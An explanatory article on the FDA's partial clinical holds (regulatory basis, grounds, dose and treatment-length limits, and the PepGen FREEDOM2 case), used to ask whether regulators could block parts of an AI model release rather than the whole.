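# Partial clinical holds, and whether an AI release could be held in part

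## What a clinical hold is, and what it means to hold only part

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a planned trial of an experimental drug or suspends one already under way. The order can cover all of a company's testing of the drug in people, or it can be a partial clinical hold, which covers only some of that testing. For example, the FDA may stop the highest dose while lower doses continue, or stop one trial and leave another running.

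Artificial intelligence has no settled counterpart to these holds. People who want a regulator to approve AI models before release, much as the FDA approves drugs, usually picture a single verdict on the whole model. As with a partial hold, an authority could instead block one dangerous ability, or access for one group of users, and let the rest of the release go ahead. Whether that could work depends a good deal on why partial holds work for drugs.

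### How an unapproved drug gets into a trial

A company may not market a new drug until the FDA has approved it. Approval depends on evidence from trials in people, and a trial requires shipping the unapproved drug to hospitals and clinics. To do this lawfully, the developer files an investigational new drug application (IND). *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, exempts an unapproved drug with an IND in effect from the approval requirement and allows its developer to ship it for use in trials. The filing's other name, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug", is more exact. The exemption covers only research, so the company may not distribute the drug commercially, test-market it, or promote it as safe or effective for the use it is still studying.

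A trial of a drug already on the market can also need an IND, for example if the dosage level, route of administration or group of patients significantly raises the risk. Under these rules, a drug's risk depends on the dose, how it is given and who takes it, and a partial hold rests on the same idea.

The sponsor is whoever starts a trial and takes responsibility for it. A sponsor can be a pharmaceutical company, a university, a government agency or a single doctor. Investigators conduct the trial and direct the administration of the drug. They follow a protocol, the written plan that fixes who receives treatment, at what dose, for how long and with what checks. A cohort is a group of participants whom the investigators treat alike, often at one dose level. A study arm is one of the treatments that the trial compares, so a trial of a drug against a placebo has two arms.

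One IND can cover many trials. The first submission sets out a general plan and the protocols for particular studies, and the sponsor adds new or revised protocols as results come in. A mature program may have several trials open under one IND, each with its own patients and doses. A partial hold needs this structure, because if every IND covered one trial at one dose, the FDA would have much less that it could hold separately.

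Trials of a drug that nobody has tested before generally run in three phases, which the eCFR describes by purpose and rough size:

| Phase | Usual number of participants | What the researchers want to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
| 2 | No more than several hundred patients | Whether the drug works against a particular disease, and its common short-term side effects |
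| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | How benefits and risks balance overall, and what doctors need to read on the label |

The phases can overlap, so a sponsor may still be testing high doses in a small Phase 1 trial while a Phase 2 trial treats patients at a lower dose. The FDA's review covers participants' safety and rights in every phase, and from Phase 2 onward it also covers the trial's scientific quality. The FDA can therefore put a hold on a Phase 2 or 3 trial because its plan is clearly too weak to meet its stated aims, but it can't hold a Phase 1 trial for that reason.

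A sponsor may not begin a trial until its IND takes effect, which happens 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a hold. The sponsor usually does not need written permission, but research under an exception from informed consent requires the FDA's written authorization first. By contrast, a new drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. A clinical hold therefore interrupts something that would otherwise go ahead, so the regulator has to act in time.

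### What a hold stops

According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, nobody may receive the drug in a proposed trial that is on hold. If the trial is already under way, investigators may not recruit new participants to receive the drug, and they should take current participants off it unless the FDA specifically permits a patient to continue in the interest of that patient's safety. For example, someone whose disease has retreated under treatment could be worse off without the drug.

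The FDA may also treat new patients and those already on the drug differently when a trial has no concurrent control group. It may put such a trial on hold because, for example, a rival drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. The agency ordinarily intends this hold to stop only further enrollment, so patients already receiving the drug keep their access.

A sponsor can also pause a trial voluntarily and resume it when it chooses. Under a clinical hold, the sponsor has to wait until the FDA notifies it that the trial may proceed.

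How much a hold needs to cover depends on what has gone wrong, and the FDA's examples of reasons for a hold differ a good deal in scope. An impurity that points to a health hazard threatens everyone who takes the drug, in any trial. Animal studies may be too limited to support a proposed dose or length of treatment, but that is little reason to hold a trial of a lower dose or a shorter course. A protocol may also lack checks for a harm found in earlier studies, but other protocols for the same drug may include them.

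An invented program makes the difference concrete. A sponsor is developing a pill for a chronic disease and has two trials open under one IND. Trial 1 is a Phase 1 study with three cohorts of eight people, who take 10, 30 or 90 milligrams a day. Trial 2 is a Phase 2 study in 200 patients, half of them on 30 milligrams and half on a placebo. Three different discoveries could lead to three different orders:

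- The sponsor finds a hazardous impurity in all of its stock, and the FDA imposes a full hold.
- Blood tests show signs of liver injury in the 90-milligram cohort and nowhere else, and the FDA holds that dose.
- The 90-milligram cohort is well, but earlier studies hinted at liver trouble and the protocol for Trial 2 includes no liver tests. Trial 1 does include them. The FDA holds Trial 2.

| Part of the program | Full hold | Partial hold on the 90 mg dose | Partial hold on Trial 2 |
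|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, 10 mg cohort (8 people) | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Trial 1, 30 mg cohort (8 people) | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Trial 1, 90 mg cohort (8 people) | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Trial 2, 30 mg arm (100 people) | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Trial 2, placebo arm (100 people) | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| People who come off the drug by default | 124 | 8 | 100 |

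The hold on the dose disrupts the program very little. Eight people stop treatment, and 116 go on taking the drug while the sponsor works out what happened to those eight people's livers. But if 30 milligrams does the same damage more slowly, the 108 people on that dose are still in danger, and the FDA should have held that dose too. A full hold avoids that mistake but makes a different one likely, because it takes the drug away from people it may be helping and ends the placebo comparison that would have shown whether it helps.

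The partial hold in this example works mainly because the doses are physically separate (a person in the 10-milligram cohort has no 90-milligram pills) and trained staff hand out every dose under a written plan. Both conditions need checking when the product is software.

### The parts of an AI release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A capability is anything the model can do, whether or not its developer intended it or wants the public to use it. Finding security flaws in software is a standard example, but an awkward one, because people who defend computer systems need this skill as much as people who attack them.

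Developers use safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving certain kinds of help. The developer may train the model to refuse some requests, or run a classifier, a second program that examines requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In both cases the ability may well remain in the model, and someone who gets past the safeguard may be able to use it. The developer can also sort users into access tiers, which are classes of users who get the model on different terms. Vetted security researchers, for instance, might get help with tasks that the model refuses to do for everyone else.

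All of this depends on where the model runs. Most people use a frontier model through an app or programming interface that sends each request to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter it, change the safeguards overnight or cut a user off. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download them, run the model on other machines and alter it. The developer can't recall the copies, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. Pills in a locked hospital pharmacy are more like a model on the developer's servers than one with open weights.

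A release hold is an order that delays or suspends an AI model's availability. Such holds are so far mostly a proposal, although some authorities already have powers that affect parts of a release. A partial release hold would apply to only one capability, class of users, form of access or region.

### The call for an FDA for AI

The best-known recent advocate of drug-style approval is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023. On Nayeema Raza's podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which he reckoned takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that this process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account, dates the conversation to 6 October 2026, just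 after a closed-door briefing with US senators at which Hinton had warmed to the idea that developers should prove safety before they sell. He thought AI development neither would nor should stop, and that regulators might have only a year or two to prepare.

The complaint behind the proposal is that companies now judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough. Financial Express' *Same as pharma* interprets Hinton as wanting an outside regulator to assess the risks before powerful systems reach the public.

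He returned to the subject in a November interview with *The Guardian*. According to Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, he asked that companies give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm" before releasing it. He cited thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as a warning. He thought AI should not follow the pattern of releasing a product first and suing afterwards, which he accused the big technology companies of wanting. The Lebanese news site Libnanews, in its account of the interview, describes the authority he has in mind as international.

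Hinton's remarks don't rule out conditional approval, but "more good than harm" weighs a model as a whole, which tends to lead to a single yes or no. Drug regulators have an easier comparison to make. Researchers gather evidence on a drug for a particular disease, at particular doses, in particular patients, and a drug that does more harm than good in one use may pass in another. The benefits and dangers of a general-purpose model reach the market together. Suppose a model saves millions of people some hours of work each month and also helps a handful of them break into hospital networks. A regulator that could only approve or reject the model would have to give up the saved time or accept the break-ins.

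Libnanews similarly objects that a favorable assessment under one set of conditions does not carry over to every use of a general model, because people use it for very different tasks and it can receive new tools after release. This is a fair point against a single certificate of safety. It also counts against a careless partial hold, because a boundary that fits on release day may not fit once someone connects the model to new software.

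Others in the debate have argued more about who should review a model than about how much of a release the review could block. In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a plan to give the federal government early access to new models, under a review that would not necessarily lead to blocking any of them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not supervise the testing of their own models, just as drug makers do not supervise theirs. She cited clinical trials under FDA rules as a better approach. Her comparison slightly overstates the independence of drug testing, since sponsors initiate and take responsibility for their own trials, but they do so under rules they did not write, and the FDA can stop them.

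Her article also mentions that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently decided to withhold its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks. The pause was voluntary, so no regulator had to choose its limits. Its scope matters a great deal because the danger Anthropic named was in one field, but withholding a general-purpose model from the public also keeps it from everyone who wanted it for translation, tax forms or biology homework.

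## The rules that let the FDA halt part of a program

Paragraph (a) of the FDA's clinical hold regulation, 21 CFR 312.42 in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), states that a hold "may apply to one or more of the investigations covered by an IND". This clause gives the FDA authority to stop one trial and leave another running, though the regulation never uses the word "partial".

Paragraph (d) requires the order to identify the studies it covers and to explain briefly why the FDA is acting. The list of studies matters because the FDA may also tell a sponsor about deficiencies at any time under section 312.41, and those comments are only advice unless a hold order comes with them. Suppose the FDA holds Trial 2 in the invented two-trial program and also sends the sponsor complaints about Trial 1. The sponsor must stop Trial 2 but may continue Trial 1 unchanged, although that might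 be unwise.

The regulations treat a hold on every trial under an IND differently from a hold on only some of them, though they don't use the word "partial". If every trial stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status, and the sponsor's stocks of the drug must then be returned or disposed of. The FDA can't use this rule if even one trial is not on hold. Termination is a heavier sanction and always ends every trial under the IND. The FDA generally tries informal talks or a hold first.

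### The statute came later

The FDA issued the clinical hold regulation in March 1987 under a general power, dating from 1962, to set conditions on research with unapproved drugs. Congress added the clinical hold to the statute in November 1997, through the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, and that provision now supports the regulation.

Section 355(i)(3) in title 21 of the U.S. Code (2020) lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, prohibit a sponsor from conducting an investigation if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. The Secretary has to consider the investigators' qualifications, the information about the drug, the design of the trial, the disease and the participants' health. The Secretary may also impose a hold for other reasons that regulations establish, including regulations older than the act, so the FDA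 kept the grounds it already had.

The statute doesn't mention partial holds either, but it refers to a single investigation, not a whole IND. Most of the factors it lists for judging risk also vary from trial to trial. Two trials of the same pill may have different doctors, designs, diseases and patients, so the risk can be unreasonable in one and acceptable in the other. A hold on one trial fits this wording at least as well as a hold on all of them, though the provision doesn't direct the FDA to prefer the narrower hold.

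### One unqualified doctor out of six

The FDA explained the limited scope of a hold when it published *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 19 March 1987. The rule, which the agency called the IND Rewrite, overhauled the whole system of investigational applications. In its preamble, the agency answers the public's comments on the draft.

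One commenter had asked the FDA to clarify how far a hold reaches, arguing that it would be unreasonable to halt a study with six investigators if the agency had found only one of them unqualified. The FDA replied that it would ordinarily limit such a hold to the study conducted by that investigator, citing the clause about "one or more" investigations. It also added the requirement that its first communication to the sponsor name the studies covered by the hold, so that the sponsor would know "the precise limits" of the order.

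In this reply, the FDA was agreeing to hold part of a protocol, since six investigators in one study normally follow the same protocol at different hospitals. If six investigators shared the 200 patients of Trial 2 equally, a hold on one investigator's work would affect about 33 patients.

The FDA could call one part of a study a clinical investigation in its own right because part 312 defines the term broadly, as any experiment that involves giving a drug to one or more people. A single cohort might therefore qualify. The FDA did not state this reasoning in 1987, but it would explain how the agency can hold one dose or one group of patients under a clause that mentions only whole investigations.

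The word "ordinarily" leaves room for a wider hold. Sponsors are responsible for choosing qualified investigators, and one bad choice could be an isolated mistake or a sign that the sponsor doesn't check credentials. In the second case, the FDA has reason to doubt the other five doctors as well.

The preamble contains no test for choosing between a narrow hold and a wide one. Other commenters wanted fixed notice periods and a chance to appeal before some holds took effect. The FDA refused and defended an informal, flexible procedure, because its reviewers have little time to decide whether a trial should start or continue. The FDA was discussing procedure, but the shortage of time also affects scope, because a reviewer with a few days to act may not be able to work out exactly which patients are in danger.

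### What the FDA's manuals call a partial hold

The term "partial clinical hold" appears in the FDA's instructions to its staff. The agency has one manual on holds for its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which reviews most drugs, and another for its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which reviews products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

In the drug center's manual, FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a "full clinical hold" is an order that delays or suspends all trials under an IND. A partial hold can cover "a specific protocol or part of a protocol" while other protocols, or other parts of the same one, go ahead. The biologics center's manual, FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), similarly defines a partial hold as a delay or suspension of only part of the clinical work requested under the IND.

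Both centers therefore claim the power to stop part of a single trial, such as one dose or one study arm. The manuals are instructions to staff and can't expand the FDA's legal powers, so this practice depends on reading "one or more of the investigations" broadly. The reply about the six investigators is good support for that reading, because the FDA gave it in the same document that created the clause.

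The FDA's terms are not consistent across documents. In the biologics manual, "clinical hold" on its own means an order that stops all studies, but in the regulation it covers both narrow and wide orders. A reader who sees the phrase alone therefore has to check which trials the order names. In a guidance for companies on how to answer a hold, the FDA calls a full hold "complete".

#### Holding trials that have not started

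The drug center also describes a partial hold that doesn't stop anyone's treatment. The trials currently proposed under the IND may proceed, but the sponsor may not start additional trials until it has addressed the deficiencies listed in the FDA's letter.

This form closes a gap in the timetable. The FDA has 30 days to object to a new IND before anyone takes the drug. But the FDA pointed out in the Federal Register that once trials are under way, a sponsor can significantly change their direction or scope through protocol amendments without advance notice. Without this form, the FDA would have to watch for the new protocol and act quickly when it arrived, even if it already knew that the evidence wouldn't support the next stage.

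Suppose the sponsor's animal studies in the invented program lasted three months. That is enough for Trials 1 and 2, which also last three months, but the sponsor plans a Trial 3 in which patients take the pill for a year. The FDA could let the first two trials continue and hold any longer trial until it has seen results from longer animal studies. All 124 people on the drug would stay on it.

An earlier edition of the drug center's manual distinguished a partial hold from an ordinary request for data. An order was a partial hold if the sponsor had to wait to start the next study until the FDA reviewed additional data and gave specific permission. If the sponsor could start the new protocol without waiting, there was no hold, even if the FDA had asked for more data. The 2018 manual no longer spells this out, but the distinction is still consistent with the rule that comments without a hold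 order are advice.

This form of hold doesn't quite fit the regulation. Paragraph (a) allows the FDA to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one, but this order may block a trial that the sponsor hasn't yet proposed. The biologics center's definition doesn't mention this form.

### The grounds for a hold

Paragraph (b) of the regulation lists the reasons for which the FDA may impose a hold. They depend on the phase and type of trial:

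| Type of trial | What the FDA has to find |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury; or the investigators lack the training and experience for the trial; or the investigator brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete; or the IND contains too little information to assess the risks; or a trial for a life-threatening disease shuts out men or women who could have children, because of a possible risk to fertility or offspring |
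| Phase 2 or 3 | Any of the Phase 1 grounds; or the plan is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated aims |
| Expanded access, which gives patients an unapproved drug mainly as treatment | The use does not meet the criteria for such access, or a new submission does not comply with the rules |
| Any trial without an adequate and well-controlled design | Any of the grounds for Phases 1 to 3; or one of seven further reasons, such as interference with a better-designed trial |
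| Research with an exception from informed consent, such as some emergency research | Any of the grounds for Phases 1 to 3; or the special conditions for the exception are missing |

The investigator brochure tells the trial's doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug. The ground about excluding men or women has exceptions. For example, a trial may admit only men if the sponsor is running another trial at the same time that admits women with reproductive potential. The FDA added this ground in *Investigational New Drug Applications; Amendment to Clinical Hold Regulations* (2000).

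The broadest ground for a hold is unreasonable risk, which covers dangers the rules don't list separately. For example, the rules list poor manufacturing as a reason to terminate an IND but not as a reason to hold a trial. The FDA explained in 1987 that it could still hold a trial over a manufacturing fault that exposed participants to an unreasonable and significant risk.

Commenters disagreed about whether weak design should be a ground for halting a trial. One wanted the FDA to apply this ground in Phase 1 as well, arguing that nobody can judge whether a study is safe without looking critically at its science. Others thought the agency should not stop any trial over its scientific merits alone. The FDA kept the ground for Phases 2 and 3 because it didn't want people to take risks in a trial that could have no scientific or regulatory value. Because the rule requires a design to be "clearly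 deficient", the agency has a substantial burden to show that a flaw is critical.

The FDA accepted that a few poorly designed Phase 1 studies might go ahead. It wanted to avoid obstacles to innovation at that early stage, and it would still review those studies for safety.

### Why scope is a matter of judgment

The same grounds apply to full and partial holds. The biologics manual lists them once for all holds. FDA's *Guidance for Industry and Clinical Investigators*, which deals with misconduct by investigators, cites the same paragraphs for "a full or partial clinical hold".

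The grounds for a hold limit how much of a program the FDA can halt, because the regulation ties each ground to a proposed or ongoing investigation. The FDA needs a reason that applies to every trial it holds, so a bad design in Trial 2 doesn't justify stopping Trial 1. A misleading brochure is more likely to affect the whole program, because doctors in several trials may rely on it, but the error might concern only people with kidney disease, whom only one trial admits.

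The FDA has a lot of discretion within that limit. To decide whether liver injury at 90 milligrams justifies holding the 30-milligram dose too, the agency has to ask whether the injury depends on the dose, whether similar drugs have caused it at lower doses, and how soon it would appear. Two careful reviewers could answer these questions differently from the same blood tests.

The regulation doesn't require the FDA to choose the narrowest hold that would protect participants, or to explain why a narrower one wouldn't be enough. The biologics manual gives staff only general directions. For a trial already under way, they should consider what the center knows about the drug and relevant similar products, and the status and phase of the study. They should also look for problems they can resolve with the sponsor in time to avoid a hold or make it partial. A sponsor that quickly offers to drop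 the 90-milligram cohort may therefore have some influence on the hold's scope.

This freedom lets the FDA match an order to a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, but it also means a sponsor can't predict with much confidence how far a hold will reach. If the drafters of a similar power over AI releases copied the list of grounds, they would leave the hardest decision, how far an order should reach, to whoever issues it.

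### Holds that ordinarily stop only new enrollment

One passage of the regulation gives some guidance on scope. It concerns trials without an adequate and well-controlled design, meaning a design whose results could properly show whether the drug works. Many of these trials are open studies, in which everyone knowingly receives the drug.

The extra grounds for placing such trials on hold date from when the government was making experimental drugs more widely available. The Pink Sheet's *Parallel Track Policy Statement and Accompanying Clinical Hold Reg Move to OMB*, a trade-press account, describes the FDA preparing them together with the parallel track policy, which offered unapproved drugs to people with AIDS who could not join a controlled trial. But patients who are sure of getting a drug this way have less reason to enter a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and without that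 trial nobody learns whether the drug works.

The FDA may therefore put an open study on hold to protect a controlled one. When both test the same drug under one IND, the hold has to be partial, because a full hold would also stop the controlled study it was meant to protect.

The FDA ordinarily intends such a hold to stop only further enrollment if the open study has no concurrent control group (a comparison group treated over the same period). The same applies to holds imposed because a rival drug is better or because there isn't enough of the drug for both kinds of study.

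Suppose an open study of the invented pill has enrolled 40 of a planned 100 patients while Trial 2 still has too few. Under an enrollment hold, the 40 keep their treatment, and the patients who would have filled the other 60 places may consider Trial 2 instead. Taking the drug away from the 40 would do little for Trial 2, which might not accept patients who have already taken the pill.

A partial hold is less suitable when the drug is scarce. The 40 patients already on the drug continue to use up the supply, so stopping new enrollment only keeps the shortage from getting worse. The FDA accepts this to avoid taking treatment away from people who have begun it.

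The rules contain no similar statement for a hold based on danger to participants, or on well-controlled trials that strongly suggest the drug doesn't work. In those cases the default applies and patients come off the drug. Because the statement about enrollment includes the word "ordinarily," the FDA can still withdraw the drug from all 40 patients if, for example, the supply would otherwise run out before Trial 2 could finish.

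## Holds that limit the dose or the length of treatment

When the FDA holds a trial because the drug may hurt people, it often has to decide how much of the drug is too much. Many drugs do serious harm only above a certain dose, and the sponsor can usually show that animals or people stayed well only at the lower end of the range it wants to test. Above that, it is partly guessing. A partial hold can let the doses with evidence behind them go ahead while the higher ones wait. It can limit the length of treatment for a similar reason, because a month of evidence is little help in judging whether a year of treatment is safe.

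Such a hold is fairly easy to apply in early trials, because they usually raise the dose in steps. A small group takes a low dose, researchers check how they are, and then another group takes a higher dose. If the FDA blocks the third step, researchers can still complete the first two, and the results may help show whether the third is safe.

### From an animal's dose to a person's first dose

Before the first trial in people, most of the safety evidence comes from animals. Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and compare them with an untreated control group to find the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). The FDA's guidance for companies, *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005), defines the NOAEL as the highest dose that does not significantly increase adverse effects compared with the control group. A biologically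 important effect counts even if it appears in too few animals to be statistically significant.

The NOAEL depends on which doses the researchers chose to test. If rats stay well on 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) and fall ill on 150, the NOAEL is 50 mg/kg, though an untested dose of 100 mg/kg might also have been safe.

Giving a person the rat's dose per kilogram would usually be too much. Toxic doses tend to match better across species when researchers compare them by body surface area, and a small animal has more surface for its weight than a large one. Each species therefore has a conversion factor, Km, which turns a dose per kilogram into a dose per square meter of body surface. The Km is 6 for a rat and 37 for an adult human. The conversion is:

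human equivalent dose = animal dose × (animal Km ÷ human Km)

The sponsor then normally divides the result by a safety factor of 10. For a rat NOAEL of 50 mg/kg, the calculation runs as follows:

- 50 × (6 ÷ 37) = 8.1 mg/kg, the human equivalent dose
- 8.1 ÷ 10 = 0.81 mg/kg, the maximum recommended starting dose
- 0.81 × 60 = about 49 mg for an adult who weighs 60 kilograms

At the rat's own dose per kilogram, the same adult would take 3,000 mg.

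Sponsors usually have results from more than one species. Suppose that dogs, whose Km is 20, tolerate only 10 mg/kg of this drug. Their human equivalent dose is 5.4 mg/kg, which is lower than the rats' 8.1. The FDA recommends using the species with the lowest human equivalent dose, unless there is evidence that another species predicts human reactions better. The maximum starting dose then falls to 0.54 mg/kg, or about 32 mg.

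The safety factor allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive to the drug than animals or absorb more of it, and for symptoms, such as headaches, that animals can't report. A factor of ten is a historical convention. The FDA advises a larger one when animal studies show, for example, irreversible damage, harm without warning signs, or a steep dose-response curve, which means that a small increase in dose causes much more harm. A smaller factor may be enough if the drug belongs to a familiar class and its side effects are predictable, easy to monitor and reversible.

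The FDA wrote this nonbinding guidance for first trials in healthy adults. It gives a ceiling for the first dose but does not address how far a sponsor may raise the dose afterward, which is what most disputes over a dose cap would be about.

### Measuring what reaches the blood

Once a few people have taken the drug, researchers can measure how much of it reaches their blood by taking samples over several hours and plotting the concentration against time. The area under the curve (AUC) is the usual measure of exposure because it reflects both how much drug is in the blood and how long it stays there. A drug that stays at a low concentration all day can have the same AUC as one that reaches a high peak and disappears within an hour. The peak concentration (Cmax) is a separate measure that matters when a brief surge causes the harm.

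The safety margin compares exposure in animals with exposure in people:

safety margin = AUC in animals at the NOAEL ÷ expected AUC in people

Trial 1 in the invented program has cohorts on 10, 30 and 90 mg. Suppose these doses are expected to produce AUCs of 2, 6 and 18, and the AUC at the NOAEL is 10 in the same units. The FDA decides that no participant should have a higher expected exposure than the animals tolerated.

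| Cohort | Expected AUC | Safety margin | Effect of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 2 | 5.0 | Proceeds |
| 30 mg | 6 | 1.7 | Proceeds |
| 90 mg | 18 | 0.6 | Waits |

The FDA could write this order to hold either the 90 mg cohort or any dose with an expected AUC above 10. Exposure rises in proportion to the dose in this example, so the AUC limit would allow doses of up to 50 mg, and the sponsor might propose a new cohort at that level.

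A cap on exposure also works better when exposure is higher than expected. Some drugs exceed the body's capacity to remove them, and their AUC then rises faster than the dose. If the 30 mg cohort had an AUC of 9 instead of the expected 6, the cap would leave very little room to increase the dose, but an order that barred only the 90 mg dose would still allow 60 mg.

Average exposure also understates the risk to people who clear the drug slowly. Someone who clears it half as fast as the average participant has about twice the exposure, so a slow clearer in the 30 mg cohort would have an AUC of about 12, which is already above the level the animals tolerated. A reviewer worried about such people will want a margin well above 1.

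The size of the margin is partly a matter of judgment. The FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010) contains standards that regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). It suggests ceilings for exploratory trials, which are small early studies not meant to treat anyone. In one kind of single-dose study, exposure can go up to half the exposure at the NOAEL, provided doctors can monitor and reverse the harms expected from animal studies. If the FDA applied that ceiling to Trial 1, the highest permitted AUC would be 5 and the 30 mg cohort would have to wait too.

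In exploratory trials in which people take the drug for up to 14 days, the recommended ceilings are sometimes higher for a drug that has proved toxic in animals than for one that has not. If neither animal species shows any toxicity, human exposure should stay at or below a tenth of the exposure at the highest dose tested, using whichever species had the lower exposure. If only one species shows toxicity, people may receive as much as the NOAEL in that species, although a separate limit based on the other species may be lower. If both species show toxicity, the trial can look for the highest dose that people tolerate. The higher ceilings make some sense, because doctors who have seen what an overdose does to animals know which organ to watch and roughly when to stop.

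Results from human participants can justify raising a dose limit. *M3 (R2)*, a set of questions and answers from the European Medicines Agency, covers a case in which participants have reached one fiftieth of the highest animal exposure without side effects from the drug. In a short trial, the sponsor may then cautiously raise exposure to as much as one tenth of that animal level, unless a lower dose causes adverse effects. A hold based on animal results may likewise become too strict as the permitted cohorts finish.

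### Why short animal studies support only short trials

A dose that does no damage in two weeks may do some in six months. The drug may build up in the body, or it may injure an organ slightly every day until the organ can no longer repair itself. Two weeks of animal results can't rule this out, however large the safety margin.

The ICH standards therefore tie the length of a trial to the length of the animal studies behind it. Researchers should test two species of mammal, one of them not a rodent, for at least these periods:

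| Longest treatment in the trial | Rodent study | Non-rodent study |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks to 6 months | As long as the trial | As long as the trial |
| More than 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Trial 3 in the invented program was to last a year, but the sponsor had only three months of animal results. A trial of that length would ordinarily need a six-month study in rats, for example, and a nine-month study in dogs.

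In some circumstances, sponsors can start a trial planned for more than three months with three-month animal results from both species, as long as complete results from the longer animal studies arrive before anyone's treatment passes three months. Patients in Trial 3 could then start their year of treatment while the dogs were still on the drug. If the dog study ran late, a partial hold could limit each patient to three months of treatment without stopping those who had just joined.

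The FDA allows exceptions where waiting would harm patients. Case by case, treatment can continue for longer than the animal studies did if patients have clearly benefited from it. Companies can also shorten, postpone or omit particular animal studies for life-threatening or serious diseases that have no effective therapy.

Other dangers are greatest in the first weeks of treatment. Suppose a pill causes liver injury in a few people, always within two months of their first dose. Patients who have taken it for a year have probably passed the worst of the risk, so a hold could take recent starters off the drug while long-term patients continued. When the FDA imposed a partial hold on Sanofi's trials of tolebrutinib in 2022, patients could reportedly stay on the drug or not depending on how long they had already taken it.

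### Falling blood pressure in mice

Real holds are more complicated than the calculations. PGN-EDODM1 is a drug from the US company PepGen for myotonic dystrophy type 1, an inherited disease that wastes the muscles. The disease produces faulty RNA, which disrupts splicing, the step in which cells edit genetic instructions before making proteins. The drug is an oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that resembles genetic material, and patients receive it by intravenous infusion.

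The FDA had halted the program once before, when it put PepGen's first trial on hold in 2023. It later let the trial begin. According to Maia's *FDA lifts clinical hold on Phase 1 study of PepGen’s therapy*, the agreed design included single doses of 5, 10 and 20 mg/kg. PepGen (2025) later reported that patients generally tolerated a single dose of 15 mg/kg well.

The next trial, FREEDOM2, gives patients four doses, one every four weeks. In March 2026 the FDA placed it on partial hold. PepGen said the FDA's questions were about earlier laboratory and animal studies, and the company's announcement mentioned no limit on the dose. Nobody in the United States had joined the trial, so no patient had to stop treatment. Patients in Canada and Britain continued to receive 10 mg/kg, and regulators in South Korea, Australia and New Zealand had recently cleared the trial to open there.

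PepGen gave more detail to financial analysts at Guggenheim Securities. Fierce Biotech's *PepGen hit with partial clinical hold, analyst blames 'understaffed FDA'* reports that the drug had lowered blood pressure and body temperature in mice but not in monkeys or people. The analysts attributed the difference to the speed of the infusion. Mice received the drug faster, which produced a higher peak concentration, and the effects disappeared when researchers slowed the infusion.

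If the danger came from the drug's peak concentration, a cap on the dose would be a poor way to prevent it. A minimum infusion time would address it more directly. The second trial's four doses of 10 mg/kg add up to 40 mg/kg over 12 weeks, twice the largest single dose the FDA had allowed in the first trial. But a single infusion of 20 mg/kg should produce a higher peak than one of 10 mg/kg given at the same speed, so the FDA would have had a stronger reason to object to the first trial than to the second.

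The FDA may have had repeated treatment in mind instead. BioSpace's *PepGen’s Mid-Stage Myotonic Dystrophy Study Hit With ‘Surprise’ Pause* reports that the FDA's questions were about a subchronic mouse study, in which animals receive the drug repeatedly over weeks or months. Such a study is more relevant to four doses than to one. The public account of the FDA's reasons comes from PepGen, directly or through analysts, and the company had a strong incentive to present the finding as peculiar to mice.

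PepGen had submitted the mouse results in mid-2024, which made the timing look odd. Guggenheim's analysts blamed an "understaffed FDA". Paul Matteis, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel quoted by BioPharma Dive, thought PepGen's request to open American sites had probably led reviewers to look at the old data again. That would be a reasonable time to do so, since a result that seemed tolerable for one dose may need another look when patients are about to receive four doses.

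Showing that an animal finding doesn't apply to people is an ordinary part of drug development. For one older family of oligonucleotides, the FDA regards monkeys as the most appropriate species because they suffer the same dose-limiting side effect as humans, while rodents don't. But each new drug needs its own evidence, and PepGen's was still incomplete eight months later.

By then the trial abroad had produced results. PepGen (2026) wrote to patients on 10 November that six people had received all four doses of 10 mg/kg. On average the drug corrected 46.5% of their splicing errors, compared with 6.8% in four people on placebo. Side effects related to treatment were mild or moderate, and included nausea and temporary increases in protein in the urine. There were four mild events involving the kidneys. Alvarado (2026) reported in *PepGen soars on promising early data for muscular dystrophy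 drug* that PepGen's shares rose more than 90% that day. If severe drops in blood pressure were common at that dose and infusion speed, at least one would probably have occurred among the six patients, but a trial this small could easily miss a rare reaction of this kind.

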